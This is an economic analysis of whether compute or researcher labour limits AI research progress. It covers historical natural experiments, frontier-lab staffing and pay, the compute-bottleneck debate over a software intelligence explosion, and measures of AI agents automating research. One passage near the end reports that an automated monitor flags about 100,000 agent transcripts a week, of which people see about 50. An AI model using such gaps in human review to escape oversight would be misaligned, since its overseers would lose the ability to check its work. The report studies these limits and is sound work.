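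This effect is surprisingly large. The average project received 90% of its recommended time, so ten percentage points is about 11% more compute. If that yields 15% more papers, the elasticity of output with respect to compute is above 1, and doubling compute would more than double the number of papers. This could happen near the end of a project, when a few more hours let researchers finish a simulation, but it can't continue indefinitely.

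The study also provides little direct evidence about AI. Its most common fields were materials research and biophysics, where scientists often need large simulations that have no substitute. It includes only projects with at least one paper, so it can't show whether extra time leads to papers from projects that would otherwise produce none.

*Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science* (Aldighieri and Malpassi, 2026) studies a larger change, the arrival of the first computers at 184 American universities between 1950 and 1970. Computers were so expensive that similar universities often got them years apart. New York University installed a UNIVAC I in 1952, and the University of Chicago got the same model in 1958. Researchers could seldom use a computer elsewhere, so there was little of the leakage that complicates the study of export controls.

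Aldighieri and Malpassi compared fields that had relied heavily on manual calculation in the early 1940s with fields that had not, then checked how this difference varied between universities with a computer and those still waiting for one. After ten years, the calculation-heavy fields in the physical sciences had gained about 15% in output relative to the others, and their papers received 22% more citations. These estimates could be biased if universities bought computers when they were already planning to expand those fields.

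The gains from computers were largest where researchers already knew what they wanted to calculate. In 1922, Lewis Fry Richardson described how to forecast the weather by calculation, but no one could do it fast enough to be useful until computers arrived. Academic machine learning probably has some problems like this, such as testing whether a promising method still works in a large model, and others for which four chips are enough. Extra compute would speed up the first group far more.

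Researchers could run a similar study of machine learning if public computing programmes allocated scarce chips by formula or lottery and recorded what each group produced. The US National AI Research Resource and its British counterpart could do this, but they would need to attract a wider range of applicants than earlier programmes did. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that researchers at America's most research-intensive universities used about three-quarters of the time on national computing resources between 2014 and 2023. Results from those universities might not apply to poorer ones, which have fewer chips of their own but also fewer engineers to help researchers use a large machine.

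## How researchers' numbers and skill affect the pace

Extra chips help a research group only if its researchers can use them well. They have to choose a question worth answering, design experiments that answer it, and build systems that run without hidden errors.

Researchers' choice of question can matter more than anything they do afterwards. In 2023, for example, a lab could have used its research compute to make pretraining slightly more efficient or to teach models to reason in steps. Epoch AI judges that reasoning gave a much larger efficiency gain than most other innovations. A lab that chose pretraining could have fallen behind even if it ran every experiment perfectly.

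In a well-designed experiment, different results would lead to different decisions. Suppose a researcher trains one model on an old mix of text and another on a new mix that is also 20% larger. If the second model does better, the lab has paid for two training runs but the researcher still can't tell whether to change the mix or simply use more text.

Engineering skill matters because a large training run has many parts, and a fault in one can spoil the rest. The economist Michael Kremer described this kind of work in his 1993 O-ring theory, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. If a run depends on 100 steps and engineers get each one right 99% of the time, the whole run works only 37% of the time. If they get each step right 99.9% of the time, the run works 90% of the time. Hiring more engineers with a 99% success rate would not achieve this unless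 they caught one another's mistakes. Debugging and failed runs took almost 14% of the compute for the speech model Moshi.

### Research taste

Research taste is the skill of choosing productive experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn also include choosing interesting problems and interpreting results in their definition. But their test gives everyone the same problems, so it doesn't measure how well researchers choose them. They express taste as a multiplier on compute, so a researcher who reaches an expert's score with half the experiment compute has twice the expert's taste.

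Good taste in research ideas is worth far more in a lab with a lot of compute. Suppose each trial of an idea uses $100,000 of compute, and one in 50 of a researcher's ideas works, compared with one in ten for a colleague with better taste. With $10 million of compute a year, the researcher would average two successes and the colleague ten. The researcher would need $50 million a year to match the colleague. In a university group that can afford one trial a year, the same difference in taste would produce one extra success about every 12 years.

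Taste is hard to distinguish from luck. If 1,000 researchers each try 20 ideas, and every idea has a one in 50 chance of success, about seven of them will have three or more successes by luck alone. Those seven will look like exceptional talents, and rival labs may bid for them. The problem is worse for what researchers call "yolo runs", large training runs that change many things at once without testing each change first. Epoch AI mentions a knack for these as one possible reason some researchers earn so much. A person who has led two successful yolo runs may have rare judgement, but two runs are too few to tell.

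It is also hard to show that anyone can accurately rank experiments before running them. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had AI agents propose and rank 415 experiments, then had every one attempted. The study did not show that the agents' top-ranked experiments were better than the ones they had written down first. Labs could run the same test on their own staff by recording forecasts before each experiment and occasionally running ideas they had rejected, to learn whether those ideas would have done better than the ones they chose.

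### Why each extra researcher adds less

Doubling a lab's staff seldom doubles its progress, partly because people duplicate each other's work. Suppose a field has 100 promising ideas and each researcher picks one at random. Fifty researchers will try about 40 different ideas, 100 will try about 63, and 200 will try about 87. The first doubling raises the number of ideas tried by 60%, and the second raises it by only 37%. In Jones's equation, λ, the return to more effort at a given moment, would be about 0.7 for the first doubling and 0.45 for the second.

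Researchers can avoid duplication by telling each other what they are doing, but this takes time too. A team of ten has 45 pairs of people who might need to talk, and a team of 100 has 4,950. Managers can reduce the number by dividing people into groups, but then a group may not hear about a result it needs. New staff also take up experienced staff's time. Frederick Brooks, who managed large software projects at IBM, concluded in 1975 that adding people to a late project makes it later. If a lab triples in size in a year and nobody leaves, two-thirds of its staff have been there less than a year.

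New researchers also have to share the lab's chips. In the earlier example where compute had a weight of 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raised research effort by between 25% and 37%, depending on how easily labour replaces compute. Buying more chips with each hire solves this problem, but researchers may still duplicate each other's work and have to spend time coordinating.

These limits affect skill less than headcount. A lab that finds a good method can use it in every training run. A method that saves 10% of compute is worth $10 million a year to a lab that spends $100 million a year on chips, and $1 billion to a lab that spends $10 billion. The economist Sherwin Rosen showed in 1981 that small differences in talent produce very large differences in earnings in markets like this, where one person's work can serve everyone.

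The advantage of skill is greatest when a lab will use only the best of several solutions. If the quality of researchers' solutions follows a bell curve, the best of ten is typically 1.5 standard deviations (a measure of spread) above average, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. A researcher whose typical solution is 2.5 standard deviations above average is therefore as useful to the lab as 100 average researchers working on the same problem.

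This reasoning fits some research better than other research. In cleaning data, writing tests and keeping a cluster running, everyone's work adds up, so ten competent people achieve far more than one brilliant person. In algorithms, most of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could explain came from two changes, the switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla rule, which is consistent with a few people mattering a great deal. But the Transformer paper had eight authors, who built on earlier work by many others, and someone else might have found the same design a year or two later.

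### How fast lab staff have grown

Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate by Epoch AI that total staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* gives annual growth rates of 2-fold for OpenAI, 2.4-fold for Anthropic and 1.4-fold for DeepMind.

Anthropic has continued to grow at about the same speed. It had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to its stock market listing filing, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. OpenAI planned to nearly double its staff to 8,000 during 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026). The Information has the figures for 2023, when both companies were much smaller.

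| Company | Period | Staff | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | During 2023 | 85 to 300 | 3.5-fold |
| Anthropic | End of 2024 to September 2026 | 940 to 5,300 | 2.7-fold a year |
| OpenAI | February 2023 to late 2023 | 375 to 770 | 2.1-fold |
| OpenAI | During 2026 (planned) | To 8,000 | Nearly 2-fold |

These counts are not fully comparable. Epoch AI's *AI companies* aims to count full-time permanent staff, which leaves out the contractors who produce much of the training data. For Google, it counts only the main AI division, so it may omit the kinds of support staff it includes for OpenAI.

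The number of researchers has probably grown more slowly than total staff. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, classified the jobs labs were advertising in early March 2026. Research made up only 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. The share of sales and related roles had risen over the previous year from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Job advertisements are an imperfect guide to hiring, since one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none, and labs may recruit their best researchers without advertising.

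The difference could still be large. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, 400 of them researchers, and grows to 2,500 in a year. If research accounts for 12% of the new jobs, the lab gains 180 researchers. Its total staff has grown 2.5-fold, but its research staff only 1.45-fold.

This affects the return to research, which Cunningham and colleagues put at 1 by assuming that the number of researchers tripled every year. They weight the growth of each input by its share of spending. If labour is 40% of spending and the number of researchers grew only 1.45-fold a year, effort grew 2.2-fold and the return would be about 1.4, meaning that a given increase in effort produced more progress than their calibration implies.

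Compute has grown faster than staff. Based on spending figures in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's annual compute spending per employee rose from roughly $2 million in 2023, using the average of staff counts at the start and end of the year, to about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, annualized. Each dollar also buys more computing power than it did in 2023. By itself, this growth in compute would make an extra researcher more valuable relative to an extra chip, unless researchers now need much larger experiments to learn anything.

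### What researchers' pay reveals

Pay is the most visible sign that AI researchers are scarce. Epoch AI reports that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the lower cost of living in China. Epoch AI also estimates that academic postdocs, who are researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate, earn about $50,000 a year, while the most sought-after people in the field earn over $30 million.

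The largest offers are much higher. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The New York Times reported on 31 July that Meta had offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years.

Anthropic spent $1.71 billion on personnel across its whole workforce in the third quarter of 2026, three and a half times as much as a year earlier, according to a filing covered in TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. That is about $322,000 per employee for the quarter, nearly two-thirds of it in stock. The total also includes payroll taxes and benefits.

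The value of Anthropic employees' stock can be a misleading measure of what the company had to pay to hire them. IBTimes UK reports that by June 2026, employees' outstanding options were worth $98 billion on paper after subtracting the cost of exercising them. The average exercise price was $2.89 a share, while selected shareholders sold at $25.91 in April. Most of this wealth comes from the rise in the company's value after it granted the options. An employee who joined in 2022 accepted a salary and options of uncertain value, so what those options turned out to be worth is weak evidence of the price of talent in 2022 or today.

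Rivalry between companies can raise researchers' pay, so high pay alone does not show that the field is short of researchers. Imagine a researcher who would add $10 million of value to either of two competing labs. Whichever lab employs her also launches its product earlier and earns $40 million of profit that would otherwise go to the other. Each lab would then pay up to $50 million to have her, but the total amount of research stays the same if she moves between them. Her salary reflects the labs' competition for that profit, and training ten more people like her would probably reduce it a great deal.

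Abundant compute also raises researchers' pay. Tom's Hardware estimates in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. At that rate, a researcher who directs 1% of this compute controls about $119 million of it a year. If her judgement makes it 10% more productive, she is worth almost $12 million a year more than an average colleague. In an academic group with $50,000 of compute, the same 10% is worth $5,000. The 600-fold gap in pay between a postdoc and a superstar therefore doesn't require a 600-fold gap in ability. Epoch AI calls vastly superior ability the naive explanation for the gap.

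Compute per person may also explain part of the gap between American and Chinese salaries. A junior researcher with ten times as many chips produces more valuable results, so an employer can afford to pay more. Higher pay then draws researchers to the labs with the most compute. Epoch AI guesses that this is one reason the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. If this is right, some of the leading labs' talent advantage comes from their compute advantage, and treating the two as separate will overstate the contribution of talent.

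High pay can suggest that labour is not the binding constraint, because it shows that companies are free to bid for researchers. Labour is more likely to be the constraint where an employer can't raise pay. For example, a university with a fixed salary scale may lose a machine learning engineer to a company because it can't pay another $100,000, even if that engineer would have let it use millions of dollars' worth of donated computing time.

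Anthropic's spending fits the view that compute has become a larger expense than labour. Its personnel costs in the first half of 2026 come to about $3.1 billion, roughly half of what it spends on compute for training, research and internal use. That figure overstates the cost of research labour because it includes sales staff, but it also leaves out $2.9 billion of stock awards that the company will record only when it lists its shares. Even if those awards were included and every employee were counted as a researcher, labour would cost only about as much as the compute.

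### Meta's hiring drive

Meta's hiring in 2025 is a test of how quickly money can buy research talent. The company's Llama 4 models disappointed many developers that April. In June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of its AI work. Within weeks his new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, had hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

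So a company with enough money could assemble a leading team in one summer, but producing a model took much longer. Meta released Muse Spark, its first model under Wang, on 8 April 2026, about ten months after he joined. The new staff had to learn Meta's systems, run their experiments and train the model, and higher salaries could do little to speed up any of these steps.

Even a large improvement from Llama 4 to Muse Spark would not show what the new researchers contributed, because Meta changed so much else. Its capital spending, most of it on data centres and chips, rose from $39 billion in 2024 to $72 billion in 2025. The Scale investment gave Meta closer access to a major data supplier. Meta reorganised its AI teams and cut about 600 jobs from them in October 2025. Every lab could also use methods in 2026 that nobody had published when Meta trained Llama 4, including better ways of training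 models to reason.

A fairer test would compare Meta with a company that invested similarly in chips but hired normally, to see which improved more relative to the frontier. No company matches Meta closely enough. xAI is the closest, since it also built large data centres quickly, but it was a new company that had to recruit nearly all its staff during the same period.

The effect on the field as a whole could have been smaller than the effect on Meta, or even negative. OpenAI and Google DeepMind lost the researchers Meta hired, and teams on both sides spent months reorganising. The field benefited only if the researchers had better ideas or more compute at Meta than they would have had elsewhere, or if the high pay attracted new people into AI research. New entrants need years of training, so they would not affect the models of 2026.

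### When scientists die, flee or move

Historians and economists have better evidence from events that removed scientists for reasons unrelated to their work. Fabian Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) comes closest to a direct comparison of people and equipment. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities, and some departments lost many while others lost none. During the Second World War, Allied bombs destroyed some science departments' buildings but not others. Waldinger compared how much departments' scientific output fell after each kind of loss.

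When a department lost 10% of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations and was still lower decades later, whereas losing 10% of its buildings reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. Losing outstanding scientists did the most harm, largely because departments then hired weaker successors. In an earlier study of the same dismissals, Waldinger found no evidence that the colleagues who stayed became less productive.

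This is strong evidence that good people are hard to replace, but it does not settle whether researchers or chips matter more in machine learning. Mathematicians and theoretical physicists can work in a borrowed room, but training a large model requires chips. Governments also rebuilt the universities, so the study compares a temporary loss of buildings with a permanent loss of people. Replacing 10% of a department's scientists may also cost far more or less than replacing 10% of its buildings, so the results do not show which loss would be cheaper to repair.

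Science as a whole lost less than Germany did. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger (2014) studied Jewish chemists who fled to the United States. Patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields compared with the fields of other German chemists, mainly because the émigrés attracted new researchers to those fields. Similarly, when a leading machine learning researcher moves to a different company or country, the former employer's loss can be severe and lasting, but the field gains if the researcher can share what they know. If the new employer is a frontier lab that keeps its methods secret, the lab would capture more of the benefit itself.

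In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang compared the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly with similar researchers whose eminent co-authors had survived. After a death, the co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The fall was greatest for those who worked on similar topics to the scientist who died, and it depended little on whether the two had worked in the same place. The scientists who died had evidently provided ideas that their co-authors could not easily get from someone else.

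A leading scientist may have dozens of co-authors, so a fall of 5% to 8% in each one's output adds up. For 40 co-authors of average productivity, the total loss equals the output of two or three scientists, in addition to the star's own. But a later study by Azoulay and colleagues (2019) shows that the wider field can benefit. After a star died, scientists who had never worked with that person published roughly 8% more in the star's area, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Stars can hold back a field when others are reluctant to challenge them. Reputation may protect stars less in machine learning, where anyone can check a new method against a benchmark, but a star who controls a lab's compute budget could still prevent colleagues from testing rival ideas.

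In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin tracked AI professors who left North American universities for companies between 2004 and 2018. They compared the later careers of students at universities that lost more or fewer of these professors. Students from the affected universities founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money. The effect was significant for departures of tenured professors and deep learning specialists, and at leading universities. Gofman and Jin conclude that the students had learned less about AI. The study measured start-ups, not research, and professors may have been more likely to leave universities that were already in decline, although Gofman and Jin ran checks that make this less likely. Their finding suggests that when a company hires a professor, its lab gains a researcher immediately but the field trains fewer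 capable people over the following decade.

Limits on immigration have had mixed effects on patenting. Moser and Shmuel San studied the American quotas of the 1920s, which kept out many scientists from eastern and southern Europe. In those scientists' fields, patenting by American-born scientists fell by around two-thirds relative to other fields, which suggests immigrants had made local scientists more productive. But Kirk Doran, Alexander Gelber and Adam Isen (2022) studied the lotteries for H-1B visas, which allow companies to employ skilled foreigners, and found that winning an extra visa had no significant effect on a firm's patents. Who the immigrants were probably explains much of the difference, since the quotas excluded some of the world's leading scientists, while the lottery visas typically went to programmers or engineers whose employers could hire someone similar.

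When other inputs stay fixed, new researchers can mostly displace existing ones. This happened after 1992, when Soviet mathematicians arrived in the United States but the number of university jobs and journal pages hardly grew. George Borjas and Kirk Doran (2012) compared American mathematicians whose research overlapped with Soviet specialities to those in other areas. Those with overlapping research published less, and more of them moved to weaker universities or stopped publishing. The newcomers' papers roughly filled the gap, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that they greatly increased total output.

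Compute for experiments could have the same effect in machine learning. If a hundred excellent researchers joined universities with no additional chips, many would either take computing time from others or work on questions that need little compute. At a frontier lab that is adding chips faster than staff, the same hundred people would have far more compute to work with.

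## How AI research agents change which input is scarce

A lab that once needed people to write code, start experiments and read the results can now use some of its chips for inference, running AI agents that do this work. Because chips can now supply labour as well as run experiments, the lab may run short of a different input.

The hypothetical lab with four engineers and 100 chips ran 20 experiments a week and left 60 chips idle. Suppose an agent can do one engineer's work, using two chips to run and ten for its experiments. The idle chips then support five agents, and the lab runs 45 experiments a week. All the chips are now in use, so compute has become the binding constraint. Before the agents, spending another $250,000 a year added five experiments a week if it went to an engineer and none if it went to chips. With agents, it adds less than one if the lab hires an engineer and about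 five if it buys chips.

Labour becomes the constraint again if agents can't do the whole job. Suppose people still have to decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean, and each engineer can do this for ten experiments a week. The lab's four engineers can then handle only 40 experiments a week, which leaves 12 chips idle. The lab needs another engineer to make these judgements rather than to write code.

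A university group whose four chips are always busy gains less from AI research agents. It can rent agents to get its code written sooner, but its experiments still have to wait for the same chips.

Cunningham and colleagues list five inputs that could hold back progress as agents improve: human labour, experiment compute, inference compute, training compute and data. Most of the debate has been about experiment compute.

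### The compute bottleneck argument

Tom Davidson sets out the argument, and replies to it, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He considers a lab where AI systems do all the research but the number of chips stays the same. The argument that progress there would soon stall has four steps:

1. Researchers can't work out by thought alone which methods will succeed, so they have to run experiments.
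2. Experiments need compute, and the lab has a fixed amount.
3. Better planning gets more out of that compute, but only up to a limit.
4. Ideas get harder to find, so each new gain takes more experiments than the last. Once the lab reaches the limit on planning, its progress slows down.

Few people dispute the first two steps. The main disagreement is over how high the limit in the third step is. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1, even unlimited labour can raise the pace only to a ceiling. Epoch AI had made the argument with an estimate of about 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. The table shows the ceiling as a multiple of the current pace, assuming that doubling research effort doubles the pace.

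| σ | Ceiling if compute's weight is 0.5 | Ceiling if compute's weight is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 0.71 | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| 0.83 | 32 | 13 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 | 165 |
| 1 | None | None |

Davidson uses a weight of 0.5. The last column uses 0.6, which is close to compute's share of OpenAI's reported research spending in 2024. With the manufacturing estimate, a lab could never advance more than about six times as fast as it does now, however many agents it ran. But a small change in either number changes this limit a lot, and no one has measured either well for AI research.

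### Getting more from the same chips

One of Davidson's replies is that researchers need experiments rather than compute itself. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Critics answer that only experiments close in size to the leading models matter, and those grow as the models do. Davidson responds that researchers may learn to predict the results of large runs from smaller and smaller ones. He also points out that the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute, so the world can run fewer of these near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. He argues that algorithmic progress should have slowed if such experiments were the constraint, and that it has not slowed.

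Training compute has grown faster than the stock of chips, but a leading lab may have kept running as many large experiments by taking a bigger share of the world's chips. Estimates of algorithmic progress could also have stayed steady while the discovery of new methods slowed, if Gundlach and colleagues are right that much of the measured gain comes from old inventions that help more in larger runs.

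Agents could also waste less compute. They can check for faults before a run starts, monitor every run and stop failing ones early. But eliminating all the debugging and failed runs behind the speech model Moshi would have allowed only about 16% more useful work. Choosing better experiments could save more, judging by the best model's results in Jaffe and Sherburn's test.

Davidson also gives reasons to distrust estimates from manufacturing. They typically measure what happens within a year or so, when a factory can't easily reorganise around a different mix of workers and machines. They cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, whereas agents could multiply research labour by thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers cleverer or faster. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that a lab would progress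 six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best one rather than its median one. That exceeds the ceiling of 5.7 in the table, so either the guess is too high or the manufacturing estimate doesn't apply.

These are good reasons to ignore the figure of 0.7, but they don't establish a higher one. Davidson puts σ between about 0.83 and 1, mainly because he discussed with AI researchers what abundant labour could do and finds the low ceilings implausible. He adds that a lab needs only one way around the shortage, such as better tools for existing models, and can choose the one that uses the least compute.

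He concludes that limited compute is unlikely to stop an acceleration in its early stages, though in his model it noticeably reduces the speed-up quite early. A thousandfold increase in labour raises the pace about 10-fold if σ is 0.83, compared with 32-fold if σ is 1. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware.

### Researchers who think ten times more slowly

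A thought experiment is supposed to show that faster thinking would speed up research even with the same chips. A lab with all of OpenAI's chips, but whose researchers thought ten times more slowly, would surely make much less progress than OpenAI. If slower thinking would reduce progress that much, the reasoning goes, faster thinking should increase it substantially.

We can test this reasoning with the production function. Suppose labour and compute have equal weight today, and thinking ten times as fast is equivalent to ten times the labour.

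| σ | Pace if researchers think ten times more slowly | Pace if they think ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.5 times slower | 1.8 times faster |
| 0.71 | 4.1 times slower | 2.4 times faster |
| 1 | 3.2 times slower | 3.2 times faster |
| 2 | 2.3 times slower | 4.3 times faster |

The two effects are equal only when σ is 1. When σ is below 1, slowing researchers down reduces progress more than speeding them up increases it. A larger expected loss in the slow lab therefore implies a smaller gain from faster thinking, although the thought experiment suggests the opposite. The thought experiment shows that labour matters at present, but not that adding much more of it would help.

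A more useful question is whether the slow lab would want more chips. If labour and compute are strong complements, the slow researchers couldn't make full use of the chips they have, and more would be nearly worthless. If they are good substitutes, the lab could use extra chips to test many designs automatically, or to run experiments at full size instead of planning careful small ones. The second case seems at least partly right, which counts against the lowest values of σ. If its researchers had always been slow, the lab would probably also have developed methods that rely more on compute.

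Faster thinking can't shorten an experiment that takes a week. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, a lab can complete at most 52 in a year, even if its researchers interpret every result instantly. More chips may shorten a run, but only if the work can be divided among them.

### What five lab researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that their company had 30 digital copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which would multiply research labour by 900. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate, and the company would have enough extra compute to run the copies.

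Most of the researchers said the main limit would be the time experiments take to run. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute. Another pointed to fields such as robotics, where progress depends on collecting data from the physical world.

The table converts their answers into multiples of the normal speed. The last two columns cover only the experimental part of a project.

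| Researcher | A past project | Overall progress | If experiments had no bugs | If experiments were as small as possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5–3 | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 2–10 | 3.3 | 1.5–2 | More than from fixing bugs |
| 3 | 8–11 or more | 20 | 2–5 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5–10 | 2–5 | "Massively" faster |
| 5 | No estimate | 3–10 | 1.05 | 1.15–1.2 |

Even in the most optimistic answer, 900 times the labour makes progress only 20 times faster. If labour and compute have equal weight and all progress comes from research effort, a twofold speed-up implies a σ of 0.5 and a 20-fold speed-up about 0.93. The answers are therefore consistent with nearly the whole disputed range of σ.

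The researchers disagreed most about how much a lab would gain by dividing its chips and staff better between projects. One expected a 5% speed-up, and another expected a project to go 10 to 100 times faster. Their estimates for small experiments also varied widely. These experiments need little compute, and coding time often limits how many are run, so abundant labour would allow many more. But one researcher warned that small tests can miss methods such as training on human feedback, which works with GPT-3 but might not have improved GPT-2. The researchers also disagreed about whether the gains would last. Researcher 4 thought three years of progress would take less than four months, but ten years of progress would still take three or four years. Researcher 5 expected the speed-up to grow over time.

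Forethought found the interviewees through professional contacts and considers them most representative of researchers who expect fast progress. The interviews took place in March 2024, before labs had much experience with coding agents. The scenario also leaves out a likely shortage of chips within the lab. To run its agents, a real lab would have to buy more chips or take some from experiments or customers.

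### How much research agents did in 2026

By 2026, frontier labs could report what their agents were doing. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which rates research tasks from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). Anthropic took the scale from Epoch AI, which had applied it to its own list of more than 60 research tasks. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", doing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

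Anthropic found that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was rated level 3 or above, and none was rated level 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that these figures come from an index that Anthropic calls a prototype and based on internal records, including Slack messages. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories and weighted each by the staff time spent on it, but published only the totals. Outsiders therefore can't check the ratings.

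Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the figure the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index measures how much of the work agents do, not how much faster the work goes. If the 26% that Claude leads no longer took any staff time, and nothing else changed, staff would get through their work 1.35 times as fast. If Claude also halved the time needed for the 64% at level 3, they would be 2.4 times as fast. But if experiments were already waiting for chips, research might hardly speed up at all.

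In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A share can't exceed 100%, so it started at 1% or less. The increase shows that OpenAI now uses more of its compute as labour, but not how much useful research that labour produces. It also doesn't show that agents can replace experiments, because much of what they do may be work that staff used to do.

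Other measures cover output, speed and the quality of decisions:

| Measure | Who measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | Anthropic | About 8 times as many in spring 2026 as in 2024 |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity gain | Anthropic | About 4-fold |
| Technical workers' estimates of their own gain | METR | 1.4- to 2-fold |
| AI research decisions in which the model did better than people | Anthropic | 64% for Claude Mythos Preview, against 50% for models from 2025 |

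All four come from Cunningham and colleagues, who say that the size of the self-reported gains is hard to interpret but the upward trend is clear. People may be poor judges of their own speed. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic staff and concluded that the answers gave little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the sample size, the questions and their framing, and noted that its own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Lines of code are a poor measure too, since agents may write more code than a task needs.

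Agents have improved fastest at work with a clear right answer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had almost mastered the test fifteen months later. But reproducing a result takes much less judgement than deciding which results are worth pursuing.

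Reviewing agents' work has also become a constraint. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the limit at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code. The company compared this to Amdahl's law, the computing rule that the slow part of a process limits the benefit of speeding up the rest. If writing code takes 80% of the time and review 20%, making the writing ten times faster makes the whole process only about 3.6 times faster, and even instant writing would make it only five times faster.

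The number of agents makes thorough human review impractical. About 30,000 were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any time in August, or nearly six for every employee. Mint reports that an automated monitor for unsafe behaviour flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people see about 50. Checking the quality of research is a different task, but staff can't read most of what the agents produce. Labs could relieve the shortage of human review by training agents to review work reliably, which would again make compute the more likely limit.

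### The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

If agents make research faster, the next model arrives sooner and makes research faster still. Progress could then keep accelerating even if a lab's compute and human staff stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong this feedback would have to be. In their model, progress accelerates if this product is greater than 1:

return to research × increase in research effort per index point × index points per unit of efficiency growth

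With efficiency and effort both tripling each year, the return to research is 1. The last number is about 6.5 because, across past models, the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows 2.7-fold (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale). This assumes that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The middle number must therefore be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher would have to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

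To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of this period, and use the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff later reported. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of 9% per point, whereas 15% per point would have produced more than a ninefold gain. They conclude that the feedback was too weak for self-sustaining acceleration over this period, but is probably getting stronger.

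This conclusion depends on several assumptions. The table changes one at a time, using figures from earlier sections where possible.

| Assumption | Threshold per point | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses | 7% | 9% |
| It grows 2.1-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate | 23% | 9% |
| The number of researchers grew only 1.45-fold a year | 11% | 9% |
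| The true productivity gain is twofold | 15% | 4% |
| Labour is 40% of research effort and σ is 1 | 15% | 4% |
| The whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points | 15% | 19% |

Two of these changes are enough to reverse the result. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the threshold falls below the estimate. If most of the productivity gain came late, recent models may already be above the threshold, even though the average since February 2025 is below it. A late gain is quite possible because early coding agents were much less useful than later ones. However, Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A gain in labour productivity also raises research effort by less when research depends on experiments as well as labour.

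The comparison has other weak points. Anthropic's staff reported the fourfold gain for Claude Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are for a different model, Opus 4.8. If models with more training compute also tended to have better algorithms, the figure of 6.5 overstates the effect of compute and the true threshold is higher. Efficiency may also bring smaller gains than past models suggest if the best methods need ever larger training runs. The calculation also leaves out revenue, which lets a lab buy more chips as its models improve.

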